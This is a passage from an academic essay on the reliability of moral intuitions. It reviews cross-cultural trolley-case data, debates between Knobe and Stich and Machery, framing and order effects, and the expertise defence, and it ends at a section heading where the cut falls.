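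His paper doesn't list the 30 studies separately. It has 26 references, and he cites about 19 of them as evidence of robustness, so he must have counted several studies from some papers. The papers cover Gettier cases, free will, causation, whether morality is objective, and other subjects. Trolley cases come up only in a study of young children and in work that looked for differences between men and women. He cites no comparison of trolley verdicts between countries. The one cross-cultural study of moral responsibility he mentions did find differences, as he says. Even if he is right about philosophical intuitions in general, these studies provide little evidence on whether people in different cultures give the same moral verdicts.

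Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accused Knobe of cherry-picking. They compiled a table of 100 studies by 205 researchers, with more than 40 million participants in total. Each study reported a difference between groups, and Stich and Machery said that Knobe had cited only four of the papers in the table.

The count of studies is correct, since the table has 100 rows. But one row, for an earlier Moral Machine study about self-driving cars, supplies 39.6 million of the participants. Stich and Machery admit that their total is "rather misleading" and say it is over 93,000 without the three largest studies. The other 97 rows add up to almost exactly that number, which is still more than seven times Knobe's total. This smaller total probably counts some people twice, because two papers by the same two researchers each report 7,263 participants.

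Fewer than half of the table's rows concern culture, and many of the rest concern personality, age, sex or style of thinking. Five rows come from one paper on Maya respondents, with about 30 people in each study. One of the largest studies, with 8,778 people, is by Konika Banerjee and two colleagues, who said in their title that moral judgments "are robust" across gender, education, politics and religion. Stich and Machery include it because it reports a gender difference. They also include Kim and Yuan's Yale survey, which found no cultural difference over the car case, and add a note pointing to a footnote in Kim and Yuan's paper. Knobe had cited the same survey as evidence of robustness.

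A study can reasonably appear on both lists, since researchers may find a small difference alongside a large similarity. With thousands of participants, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Effect sizes would show which differences are large, but the table doesn't include them.

Stich and Machery looked for studies that had found differences and stopped when they reached 100. This was a fair way to show that Knobe had left a lot out. But neither side tried to collect every relevant study, so comparing 100 with 30 can't show how often researchers who look for a difference find one.

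Stich and Machery make a better point about replication, which is that findings of agreement have plausibly had less scrutiny. The failed replications that Knobe cites all concern studies from two papers, the 2001 paper with the car case and Buckwalter and Stich's paper on gender. Both openly challenged the way philosophers work, so other researchers had a strong motive to check them, which they lacked for findings of agreement. Knobe names three later papers that repeated and extended one of the studies with children, so Stich and Machery go too far when they say that, to the best of their knowledge, no one has published an attempt to repeat the cross-cultural and developmental studies on his list.

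### Knobe's answer

In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe concedes that the differences are real and says he never meant to claim that researchers had found none. He draws a comparison with research on children, where one experiment can show both that four-year-olds don't answer exactly as adults do and that they follow the adult pattern to a surprising degree. He thinks many of the studies in Stich and Machery's table similarly show both differences and a surprising degree of similarity.

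One of his examples concerns side effects. Suppose the head of a company starts a project purely for profit, knowing that it will also affect other people, whom he doesn't care about. Americans tend to say that he affects them intentionally if the project harms them, but not if it helps them. Erin Robbins and colleagues tried similar cases in several societies and found the opposite tendency in some of them. In Samoa and Vanuatu, the person in the story was a High Chief. When the researchers made him a commoner, participants became far less willing to say that he had helped intentionally. Robbins and colleagues concluded that people there had much the same idea of acting intentionally as Americans, but a different attitude to chiefs.

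This is the sort of merely apparent conflict Bealer had in mind. The researchers tested for it by changing the story, and people's answers changed too. Nobody in this exchange gives a similar explanation for the trolley cases. Knobe examines intentional action, free will and whether judgments of beauty can be correct in detail, but mentions trolley problems only in passing.

He even suggests why moral verdicts might vary more. Parents often talk to their children about right and wrong but never teach them what to think about Gettier cases, so culture may shape moral intuitions more directly. If this hypothesis is correct, the agreement over Paul's case in the last section gives little reason to expect agreement about morality.

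Knobe and his critics are also asking different questions. Knobe wants to know where intuitions come from, and finds it plausible that many have an innate basis. For that question he can set aside differences in personality, since people with different personalities could still share the same innate capacities. Stich and Machery want to know whether intuitions are reliable. If shy and outgoing people give opposite verdicts on the same case, some of them are wrong, whatever the origin of their intuitions. Stich and Machery are therefore right to count such differences when judging whether Bealer's approximation claim is true.

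### Same pattern, opposite verdicts

Whether two groups agree about the trolley cases depends on what counts as agreement. Suppose two countries have equal populations. In Northland, 90 percent say that the bystander should throw the switch, and 70 percent say that he should push the man. In Southland, the figures are 60 and 30 percent. Both populations show the same pattern, because more people in each favour throwing the switch than pushing the man. But most Northlanders say he should push the man, while most Southlanders say he shouldn't. Across the two countries, people are evenly split on pushing the man, so half of them are wrong whichever answer is right. 75 percent say he should throw the switch, so at least a quarter are wrong about that case.

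Two groups can also rank cases in opposite orders even though most people in both give the same verdicts. Suppose that in Eastland 90 percent say the bystander should throw the switch and 85 percent say he should push the man, while in Westland the figures are 85 and 90 percent. Large majorities in both places say that he should act in both cases, so few of the verdicts need be false.

The approximation claim is about true verdicts, so it requires this second kind of agreement. Northland and Southland show that people can share a pattern perfectly while half of them are wrong about the footbridge. Knobe calls the similarities between groups surprising, and perhaps they are, but reliability depends on how many verdicts are false.

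Knobe himself provides a useful standard when he opens his 2019 paper by imagining a method that we expect to be right 95 percent of the time. If it is wrong 5 percent of the time, there is no problem, but if it is wrong 35 percent of the time, the problem is serious. Suppose that everyone in the Moral Machine survey who chose one action thought the other would be wrong. Then, averaging across countries with equal weight, at least 49 percent of the verdicts on the footbridge are false, as are at least 28 percent on the loop and at least 19 percent on the switch. If many participants thought both actions were permissible, the true minimum is lower, perhaps much lower. A survey that offered "either is acceptable" as an answer would help show how many thought so.

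The ranking holds in every country, but most participants didn't make the distinction that has puzzled philosophers, which is to approve of throwing the switch while rejecting the push. On average, 81 percent approved of throwing the switch and 51 percent said that the man should be pushed. The share who made the distinction must therefore be at least 30 percent, the gap between those two figures, and at most 49 percent, the share who didn't endorse the push. Some of those who said "push" may still have felt that pushing was worse, but a yes-or-no question can't detect this.

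Someone who wants to rely on intuitions could therefore give up the claim to know that pushing the man is wrong, and claim only that it is harder to justify than throwing the switch. The uniform ranking gives this weaker claim some support. The claim isn't trivial, because a theory that looks only at the number of deaths has to treat the two cases alike. But the researchers inferred the ranking from separate answers about each case. To find out whether people share this judgment, they would have to ask them directly to compare the two.

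Another response is that the footbridge was never an elementary case. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, a blog post about his later work, Knobe describes what recurs across groups as a tension, in which one thing draws people towards an answer and another draws the same people towards its opposite. His main example is free will, but the description seems to fit the footbridge too. A case like that is unlikely to be elementary, and people might agree much more about the man who keeps the fifty dollars he owes. This defends the approximation claim, but if the footbridge is too hard for ordinary intuition, philosophers can't use the ordinary verdict on it as evidence against a theory.

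### Accidents of upbringing

The figures so far show how many people must be wrong. Another argument concerns whether a person can trust her own intuitions. Suppose a woman in Southland feels sure that pushing the man is wrong, and then learns that she would probably have felt otherwise if she had grown up in Northland. In 2008 Knobe and Shaun Nichols wrote that it is "in some sense an accident" that a person had the upbringing she did, so if her intuitions come from that upbringing, she has to wonder whether they are any more likely to be true than other people's.

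The gap between countries suggests a minimum for how many people this argument affects. In Northland 70 percent of people say "push", compared with 30 percent in Southland. If upbringing explains the whole gap, then at least 40 in every 100 people would have answered differently had they grown up in the other country. The other 60 might have given the same answer either way. The woman doesn't know whether her own answer would have been different, however strongly she feels about the case.

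The accident of upbringing proves little on its own. Someone who learned at school that the earth goes round the sun would have believed the opposite if she had grown up in 1300. That gives her no reason to doubt it, because we have evidence that modern schools are right about this and medieval ones were wrong. The argument from upbringing therefore also needs the premise that no evidence shows one culture's training to be a better guide than another's. Nichols and two colleagues included this premise in a 2003 version of the argument, writing that there was no reason to think that the local causes of "our" intuitions track the truth better than the local causes of other people's.

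In *Who's Afraid of Cognitive Diversity?*, the philosopher Miguel Egler separates several conclusions the argument might support. One is that the intuitions are irrational. Egler challenges this by imagining two communities, one in a dangerous place where mistakes have serious consequences and the other in a comfortable place. People in the dangerous place might reasonably demand more evidence before saying that somebody knows something. The two communities would then disagree about some cases because of how they live, and neither would be irrational.

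This is a fair reply to the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't help Bealer, who needs people's intuitions to be true as well as reasonable.

The argument might instead show that the intuitions are likely to be false, or that they are unreliable. Machery has argued that when large groups disagree about a case, an intuition picked at random has only about an even chance of being correct. Egler answers by imagining a laboratory that buys a hundred microscopes of each of two types. A molecule looks round through the first type and oval through the second. A microscope picked at random has an even chance of being right. Then the supplier reports that the second type has a faulty lens that distorts round objects. The scientists can now trust the first type, even though half of all their microscopes still give the wrong answer.

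Egler thinks psychologists can sometimes do what the supplier did, by showing that one group's intuitions come from a misunderstanding or some other faulty process. His two examples concern the Gödel case and free will. But before the supplier's report arrived, the scientists were not justified in trusting either type of microscope. Egler likewise accepts that a disagreement may show intuitions to be unreliable when researchers know nothing about its psychological causes.

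Relational mobility is the nearest thing to such a report for the footbridge case. If people in tightly knit societies reject the push because they would lose their friends' trust by approving of it, one could say that fear of losing friends has distorted their intuitions and that people in looser societies see the case more clearly. But someone who rejects the push could reply that people distrust those who would push the man because pushing him is wrong, and that tightly knit societies are better at teaching this. The correlation fits both explanations, so we could not choose between them without already knowing whether the man should be pushed.

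The argument from upbringing has much less force against the ranking of the cases. People in all 42 countries were more willing to throw the switch than to push the man, so the ranking doesn't seem to be an accident of any one culture, though it could still be an accident of human psychology. Knobe points out that sceptics might trust an innate intuition less than one acquired through learning or reflection, because an innate intuition could be a by-product of a mental mechanism that serves some other purpose.

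## Experiments on the order and wording of cases

If people in two countries disagree about pushing the man off the footbridge, the cause could be upbringing, language, or who filled in the survey. Experimenters can rule out most of these causes by dividing one group of people at random and giving each half the same case, but in different words or after different earlier cases. If the halves disagree by more than chance would explain, the presentation must be responsible. The difference is a framing effect, provided that nothing relevant to the judgment has changed. An order effect is a framing effect caused by the cases people saw beforehand.

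Framing effects are harder to explain away than cultural differences for someone who trusts intuitions. People from different cultures might have different concepts, but randomly assigning people to read different versions of a case can't affect which concepts they already have.

### One disease, two descriptions

Tversky and Kahneman published the most famous example in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States is preparing for a disease that will probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. Some read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Others read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Both versions describe the same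 programmes, since saving 200 of the 600 leaves 400 to die. But 72 percent of those who read about lives saved favoured the first programme, compared with only 22 percent of those who read about deaths.

The wording affected at least 50 percent of people, the gap between the 72 percent who chose the first programme when reading about lives saved and the 22 percent who chose it when reading about deaths. The share is exactly 50 percent only if everyone who chose the first programme when reading about deaths would also have chosen it when reading about lives saved. If nobody would have chosen it both times, the wording would affect 94 percent of people, because 72 percent would choose it only in the first wording and 22 percent only in the second. The remaining 6 percent would gamble either way.

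Suppose that one programme really is better. Anyone whose choice depends on the wording is then wrong in one of the two wordings. If equal numbers of people read each version, framing alone makes between 25 and 47 percent of the answers wrong. People who would answer the same way in both wordings can be wrong too. Across the two groups, 47 percent chose the first programme and 53 percent chose the gamble, so at least 47 percent of the answers were wrong, whatever the cause.

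The calculation doesn't apply if the two programmes are equally good, because neither choice is then a mistake. Participants also answered the question "Which of the two programs would you favor?", which is about preference. Someone can prefer one programme without having the intuition that the other would be wrong. So the disease problem shows how strongly wording can affect a choice about lives, but we need other experiments to find out about moral intuitions.

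### Which trolley verdicts move

Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill tried something similar with moral dilemmas in 1996. They described throwing the switch in the trolley case either as saving the five people or as killing the one. More people agreed with throwing it when they read the wording about saving the five, although everyone knew that five people would live and one would die. Petrinovich and O'Neill also found that changing the order of the cases affected answers to some of them, including the switch case, but only when the earlier cases were similar.

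In 2012 Alex Wiegmann, Yasmina Okan and Jonas Nagel gave people five trolley cases about a man called Karl. One group began with the cases that people usually find most acceptable, and the other began with the least acceptable. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reports that 32 percent said Karl shouldn't turn the trolley in the switch case when the acceptable cases came first, compared with 68 percent when the unacceptable ones came first. Each group had only 25 people, so this is a difference between 8 people and 17, and the true effect could be a good deal smaller.

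The footbridge verdict hardly changed. In one order 76 percent said that Karl shouldn't push the man, and in the other 80 percent did. When Karl could instead drop the man onto the track through a trapdoor, the figures were 52 and 80 percent.

An earlier study by Alessandro Lanteri and two colleagues found the same contrast. In it, 94 percent of people accepted turning the trolley when they read the switch case first, and 78 percent did when they read it after the footbridge case. For the footbridge, the figures were 46 and 48 percent. So thinking about the footbridge first makes people less willing to turn the trolley, but the reverse order doesn't make them more willing to push the man.

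The order of the cases didn't affect judgments about the footbridge case, but this doesn't show that those judgments are trustworthy. Lanteri's participants were almost evenly divided about the case, so nearly half of them were wrong if they all answered the same question.

The loop case is more troubling for philosophers, because they use it to decide between explanations of the other two. S. Matthew Liao and colleagues found that 56 percent of people who had just read a case like the footbridge rejected diverting the trolley onto the loop, compared with 34 percent of those who had just read the switch case. A philosopher who relies on the loop case may therefore get a different answer depending on which case she presents before it.

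Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported an order effect on intuitions about knowledge in 2008. They used a Truetemp case, in which a man's rewired brain always gives him the right temperature. People were less willing to say that he knows the temperature if they had just read about a clear case of knowledge, and more willing if they had just read about someone making a lucky guess. The effect became a standard example of unstable intuitions, but it now looks doubtful. In *Truetemp Cooled Down* (2023), Adrian Ziółkowski and colleagues reported three large replications in which the intuition was much steadier than the original study suggested.

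Some experiments on moral judgment have also found little or no framing effect. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* reports that different framings made no significant difference to the choices of 1,040 people in a trolley dilemma. In 2010 Ross O'Hara and colleagues varied the moral word in the question, asking, for instance, whether an act was "wrong" or "forbidden", and found only a small effect. *It's not right but it's permitted* objects that the participants in that study each saw all the versions, so they may have guessed its purpose and tried to be consistent.

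### The average effect

Because the results are so mixed, they need to be averaged. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) averaged the results of 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total. Every experiment compared a positive description, such as lives saved, with an equivalent negative one, such as lives lost, so the average does not measure order effects.

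Researchers express such results as an effect size, *d*. This is the difference between the average answers of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers are spread. McDonald and colleagues got a *d* of 0.50 from between-subjects experiments, which give different people different versions, and 0.67 from within-subjects experiments, which give each person both versions. The effect wasn't necessarily larger in the within-subjects experiments, because researchers calculate *d* differently for the two designs.

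The average of 0.50 is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds a large effect. McDonald and colleagues found signs of this. Small studies with weak effects were scarce, and suspiciously many results just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They applied a standard correction that fills in the results that seem to be missing, which added 93 hypothetical studies and reduced the average to 0.22. But the correction assumes that weak results exist but went unpublished. If small studies found larger effects for some other reason, such as more striking stories, 0.22 is too low.

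Suppose that people's leanings towards yes on a yes-or-no question follow a bell curve, and that people say yes when their leaning passes a point halfway between the averages for the two wordings. Then a *d* of 0.50 means that about 60 percent say yes in one wording and 40 percent in the other. A *d* of 0.22 means about 54 and 46 percent. By the same reasoning as before, framing alone makes at least 10 percent of the answers wrong in the first case and at least 4 percent in the second.

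A shift in people's leanings changes the most answers when they are evenly split. If 90 percent of people say yes in one wording, a *d* of 0.50 would lower this only to about 78 percent, and a *d* of 0.22 to about 86 percent. Bealer would expect broad agreement of this kind about elementary cases.

On the same assumptions, Tversky and Kahneman's 72 and 22 percent correspond to a *d* of about 1.35. The average across all the experiments that used their problem unchanged was 0.55. Their effect, the most quoted one, is more than twice as large as the average, even before any correction for missing studies.

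The average also depends heavily on this one problem. McDonald and colleagues compared 243 effect sizes by type of story. Of these, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from close variants that changed details such as the catastrophe or the number of lives. Only 36 came from other stories. The average effect was 0.55 for the original problem, 0.53 for its variants, and 0.46 for everything other than the original, including the variants. If we count each effect size equally, the 36 from other stories must have averaged only about 0.3. This estimate is rough because McDonald and colleagues gave more weight to larger studies, but it suggests that we shouldn't assume a *d* of 0.50 for moral stories in general.

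McDonald and colleagues' rules exclude experiments that ask people for a choice or preference rather than a moral judgment, yet nearly half of their data comes from the disease problem, which asks people which programme they favour. They also acknowledge in a note that the experiments can't distinguish intuitions, in the sense of seemings, from other judgments. Bealer made the same complaint about Tversky and Kahneman decades ago, and it still applies.

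### Is 80 percent good enough?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of McDonald's co-authors, had argued in 2008 that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without some further argument. Demaree-Cotton replied that this depends on how large the effects are, which Sinnott-Armstrong hadn't worked out.

She subtracts the percentage of people who give an answer in one order from the percentage who give it in the other. In one of her examples, Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron told people about Nick, who sells Kathy a used car after lying about which year's cars had a defect. People rated how immoral this was when Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Lying to a friend was rated worse than lying to a stranger by 88 percent of those who began with the stranger and 66 percent of those who began with the friend. Demaree-Cotton concludes that a person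 had a 22 percent chance of answering differently in the other order.

She did this for all the relevant studies she knew of and found 30 significant effects. On average, people had about an 80 percent chance of giving the same answer. This average excludes results with no significant effect, which would have raised it. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief isn't justified if it has a 45 percent chance of being wrong. Demaree-Cotton tentatively thinks that 80 percent is good enough unless there is a specific reason to doubt the belief.

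McDonald and colleagues object that she missed many published studies and that her subtraction doesn't give the chance that a particular person's answer depends on the frame. They are right about the subtraction. As with the disease problem, the gap gives only the minimum number of people whose answers depend on the wording, so her 80 percent is the maximum who would answer the same way in both wordings, not an estimate of how many would.

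Demaree-Cotton also infers too quickly that people are reliable because they give the same answer to different wordings. Andow (2016) points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that people can be consistently mistaken. If 60 percent say an act is wrong in one wording and 40 percent say so in the other, half of all the answers are false whichever answer is correct, even if 80 percent of people would answer both wordings the same way.

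But one correction works in her favour, because someone whose answer depends on the wording still gets it right in one of the two versions. So if 20 percent of people would change their answers, framing by itself makes only 10 percent of the answers wrong. If framing were the only problem with moral intuitions, and its effects were this size, we could reasonably keep using them with some care. The larger errors come from the disagreement that remains when everyone reads the same version.

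People may also encounter many frames at once in real life. If five independent features of a presentation each had a 20 percent chance of changing someone's verdict, all five would leave the verdict unchanged only about a third of the time. Demaree-Cotton considers this worry and correctly says that nobody knew whether frames combine this way. McDonald and colleagues still listed it as an open question seven years later.

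Her best argument is that most of these experiments use strange dilemmas that leave people torn, and other research in psychology has found that framing has less effect when people hold strong views. Russ Shafer-Landau, a defender of moral intuitions, has said, surely rightly, that no change of wording would shake his belief that it is wrong to torture and humiliate a child. In Haidt and Baron's experiment, order affected whether people thought lying to a friend was worse than lying to a stranger, but nothing in the figures suggests that anyone came to approve of the lie.

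This saves the approximation claim for some cases, but those cases do little to decide between moral theories, since hardly any theory permits torturing a child for fun. The switch and loop cases can help more, but people's verdicts on them are among those that change with order or wording.

Joshua May has defended moral beliefs more generally by arguing that framing affects only a minority of them, and only in small ways. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute his estimates and argue that framing would cause trouble even if he were right. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, reply to sweeping arguments of this kind with a dilemma: either the suspicious influence isn't a main basis for people's moral beliefs, or it doesn't make those beliefs unjustified. The first option seems right for an effect that moves a verdict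 from 54 to 46 percent. It is much less convincing for the switch case in the experiment about Karl. Order apparently changed the answers of at least a third of the participants there, so a sceptic can challenge that particular verdict without a sweeping argument.

### Giving the same person both versions

Between-subjects experiments can't show which individuals would have changed their answers, so researchers have to give each person both versions to find out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect. They concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. They also wrote that all previous work on moral framing had used between-subjects designs, although the meta-analysis Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote the same year includes 19 articles with within-subjects designs.

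A person who answers differently the second time may have been undecided or pressed the wrong key, rather than responding to the frame. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, therefore had people judge the same sacrificial dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. A study like this shows how much people's answers change when the case stays the same, and only changes beyond that amount are evidence of framing.

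*Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports a much larger experiment on consistency. In it, 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases that the researchers regarded as morally equivalent, using a six-point scale. People gave different answers to the two cases in 62 percent of the pairs, counting differences of even one point. Where answers differed, the average gap was about 1.7 points, so many people must have kept the same verdict and changed only how firmly they held it.

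Everyone then judged the cases again. The two answers moved closer together in 63 percent of the inconsistent pairs, including 46 percent in which they became identical. Nothing changed in another 30 percent, and the gap grew in 7 percent. People improved more when they saw both cases on one screen than when they saw them one after the other. Asking them whether their first answers were consistent made no clear further difference. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The result still fits Bealer's view fairly well, since he expected people to correct their first intuitions. But a third of all pairs were inconsistent in both rounds.

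Seeing cases together can even reverse a judgment. In the six experiments that Sager and her co-authors report in *Moral preference reversals*, people judged two acts: directly killing one person to save many, and indirectly killing one person to save a few. They rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the acts separately, but the indirect killing as worse when they judged them side by side. Perhaps people find it hard to appreciate the number of lives saved without another number to compare it with. That would be a reason to trust the side-by-side judgment, but it would also mean that philosophers shouldn't trust judgments about isolated cases, which are the kind they usually ask for.

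### Intuitions that weaken without changing

Andow argues that framing effects matter even if people nearly always keep the same verdict, because a frame can change how strongly they hold an intuition. Suppose John and Jane both think it wrong to claim benefits one isn't entitled to, and both think the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and weakly about the second, and Jane is the opposite. They will probably design very different welfare systems, even though they share both intuitions. If the order of topics in a seminar had strengthened one intuition and weakened the other, it could have determined which theory each of them ended up with.

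Andow supports this with the averages from the experiment about Karl. On the six-point scale, the average for the switch case was 4.08 in one order and 2.68 in the other. He describes higher numbers as agreement that Karl *shouldn't* act, but the averages fit the percentages above only if higher numbers mean approval. He calculates a *d* of 0.95 for this case, and between 0.74 and 0.90 for the three other cases in which answers shifted.

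These are large effects, but they don't show how much frames weaken intuitions without reversing them. A group's average can fall because everyone becomes a little less sure, or because some people change their verdict while the rest stay as sure as before. In this experiment many people evidently changed their verdict. An experiment that gave each person both versions and looked only at those who kept the same verdict would better support Andow's point.

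He suggests that philosophers could respond by ignoring how strong their intuitions are and considering only the verdicts. He doubts they would manage it, since people often weigh intuitions without noticing. The policy would also be strange, because strength carries some information about which intuitions to trust. The psychologist Jennifer Wright found that people are more confident about cases on which their verdicts are stable. A philosopher who ignored strength would have to give a hesitant verdict on the loop case the same weight as her certainty that torture is wrong.

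Another way to avoid the problem is to rely on intuitions about reasons instead of verdicts. Someone may be unsure whether to divert the trolley but find it obvious that the death of the person on the side track counts against doing so. The philosopher W. D. Ross built his moral theory on such judgments. Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, tested whether wording affects them in a study of 199 people in Britain. Some descriptions called the agent "Abigail" and others "you". Earlier studies had found that this change affects verdicts on the switch case, but Andow found no sign that it affected judgments about what counts for or against acting.

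However, about a quarter of his participants didn't agree that causing an innocent bystander's death counts against an act. Some of them probably took "counts against" to mean "makes it wrong", since it is hard to believe that so many people think such a death doesn't matter. In a second experiment, 204 people each answered the same questions about the switch case and about pushing someone off a bridge. Between 17 and 20 percent agreed that a reason counted in one case but not in the other. If a fifth of people can misread a question this simple, misreading probably also explains some of the instability in other experiments.

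### Whether the wording carries information

Defenders of intuitions can reply that the two versions don't convey the same thing. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have developed this idea. Speakers tend to call a glass "half empty" if it was full a moment ago and "half full" if it was empty, so a listener can reasonably infer something different from each description, even though the two are logically equivalent. Similarly, an official who says that a programme "will save 200 people" may seem to be recommending it. Thibodeau and Holmes (2022) likewise hold that many framing effects come from rational principles for interpreting what people say.

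The disease problem is also ambiguous. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will survive, and "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will die. On those readings, the first programme is better in the "saved" version than in the "die" version. Researchers can test whether this ambiguity causes the effect by writing "exactly 200". Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson found in 2013 that the effect survived this change, but David Mandel reported in 2014 that it disappeared. Ambiguity may therefore explain part of the effect, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

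This reply works better for some frames than for others. In an experiment by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz, 90 percent of people said it was permissible for "John" to divert the trolley, but only 65 percent said so when the person at the switch was "you". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a framing effect. The two groups were at least judging different people, and a reader knows more about her own motives and abilities than about John's. She can also foresee how she would feel afterwards. These things could bear on whether she ought to act.

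This explanation works less well for Petrinovich and O'Neill's trolley cases. Their participants knew exactly how many people would live and die, so the words "save" and "kill" added little information. A reader might still infer that the experimenter approved of the act, but the experimenter's opinion isn't evidence about whether diverting the trolley is wrong. Following such hints may be sensible in conversation, but verdicts that respond to the speaker rather than the case are worse evidence about morality.

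If the versions really do differ, as the reply claims, people who see both together should have no reason to make their answers match. *Fallible but improvable* found that people usually did bring their answers closer when they reconsidered, and more often when they saw the cases together. Not all of those pairs were simple rewordings, so the result doesn't refute the reply for every experiment. But many people evidently didn't think the differences in presentation justified their different answers.

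### Whether an earlier case can teach something

Defending intuitions against evidence of order effects takes a separate argument, because the wording of the case stays the same. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood offered one in 2017, in *Ordering Effects, Updating Effects, and the Specter of Global Skepticism*. There is plenty of evidence that people judge a case differently after thinking about another case, which Horne and Livengood call an updating effect. But it is often reasonable to change one's mind after considering something new. It would be harder to defend intuitions if people who had considered all the same cases ended up with different opinions because they met them in different orders, but Horne and Livengood say there is little evidence of this. They add that memory, perception and ordinary reasoning are also sensitive to order, so anyone who distrusts intuitions for this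 reason may have to distrust nearly everything.

The trolley results fit quite well with the idea that people learn from the earlier case. Someone who feels sure that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong may then notice that throwing the switch also sacrifices one person to save five, and so become more doubtful about the switch. If her intuition about the footbridge is firmer, it makes sense for her to revise her intuition about the switch. This would explain why the footbridge case affects judgments about the switch but not the other way around.

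In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether people who have seen the same cases in different orders accept the same general principles. Participants judged a series of cases and then said whether they agreed with several principles. Demaree-Cotton reports that among participants who weren't academics, 46 percent in one order and 53 percent in the other agreed that it is worse to kill one person as a means to saving several than to kill one as a side effect. For the principle that actively killing someone is worse than letting someone die, the figures were 52 and 44 percent. For a principle about luck and punishment, they were 20 percent in both orders.

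A perfect learner would reach the same conclusion from the same cases, whatever the order. The participants' conclusions depended somewhat on the order, which is the kind of effect for which Horne and Livengood found little evidence. But the differences were only seven or eight percentage points, much smaller than those in the experiment about Karl. A good part of what researchers call instability may therefore be people changing their minds for a reason.

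This defends people's rationality better than it defends their first intuitions, which is a problem for Bealer. If the participants who rejected throwing the switch after reading about the footbridge had learned something, then many of those who approved of it without having read about the footbridge were wrong. Yet they were giving the straightforward verdict on a short, clear story, which we should be able to trust if the approximation claim is true. If instead the later answers were mistaken, thinking about more cases made people's judgments worse. A defender can still say that intuitions become reliable after enough comparison, which is close to what Bealer says about theories that have stabilised, but she then has to stop treating quick verdicts as evidence.

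Order effects can cast doubt on moral intuitions without casting doubt on everything. If order slightly influences what people see, they can still trust their eyes, because they can check by moving closer or measuring. They have no such independent check on whether to throw the switch in a trolley case, so the same amount of instability is a stronger reason to distrust a moral intuition than a perception.

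### Stable but inconsistent

Knobe claims that people's philosophical intuitions are stable across situations as well as across groups of people. He says he would have wrongly predicted a large effect of circumstances in every experiment he reviews, and that he has no idea why the effects didn't appear.

He is right about many of the early findings. In the 2000s, psychologists reported that bad smells, cleaning products and feelings of disgust affect moral judgments. McDonald and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis in which Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found that these effects are weaker than many psychologists had claimed. A post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog points out that other research on subtle cues in people's surroundings has failed badly in replications, while framing effects still look solid. The post argues that we should therefore stop treating framing effects as a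 sign that people's judgments are easily swayed.

Knobe distinguishes unstable intuitions from inconsistent ones. A person may have one intuition about a programme that saves 200 of 600 people and a conflicting one about a programme that lets 400 of the 600 die. Both intuitions may be stable and shared by people everywhere, but they can't both be true, because the programmes are the same.

This seems to describe the disease problem better than instability does. It doesn't make people's answers more reliable, since the same number are false either way, but it does make a remedy possible. People can't correct for a smell they haven't noticed, but they can restate a case in terms of deaths instead of lives saved, or return to the switch case after thinking about the footbridge, and see whether their verdict survives. Philosophers do this as part of their work, yet Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015)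 found that even experts on these questions were no less subject to order and framing effects.

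## Are professional philosophers more stable?

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, website visitors or paid survey-takers. Philosophers can reply that these were the wrong people to ask. If a survey found that most adults misjudge how a spinning top will move, physicists would have no reason to doubt their own judgments about it. Similarly, unstable answers from untrained people might not count against the intuitions of trained philosophers. Steven Hales, Kirk Ludwig and Timothy Williamson all gave versions of this reply between 2005 and 2007, and philosophers now call it the expertise defence.

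In 2014, the philosopher Regina Rini defended the comparison with physics and mathematics against objections from Jesper Ryberg. The comparison shows that errors in one group needn't carry over to a better trained one, but it can't show that philosophers are better trained in the relevant way. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich point out in *Moral intuitions* (2013) that the defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better.

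### What philosophers might be better at

Philosophers might understand the concepts better. Burge's patient makes a mistake about arthritis that a doctor wouldn't make. Perhaps someone who has thought about knowledge for years has likewise cleared up confusions that other people still have. In Bealer's terms, she would be closer to possessing the concept determinately.

Professional philosophers might have better theories than other people. A philosopher who distinguishes killing someone as a means from killing someone as a side effect knows what to look for in a trolley case. But philosophers also use intuitions to test theories, and a verdict that comes from a theory can't be independent evidence for it. If a philosopher objects to pushing the man off the footbridge only because she accepts a rule against using people as means, her objection adds no support to the rule.

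Professional philosophers might be more skilled than other people at reading cases. Law students learn to answer the question asked without inventing extra facts or letting a lawyer's choice of words influence them. If philosophers learn to do the same, the order and wording of cases should affect their judgments less than other people's.

Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, argue that the debate has been imprecise about what philosophical expertise is, and that a more careful version of the defence partly succeeds. They are right that the kinds of expertise need separating, because a philosopher could understand a concept well and still be bad at ignoring the wording of a story about it.

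### Who has to supply the evidence

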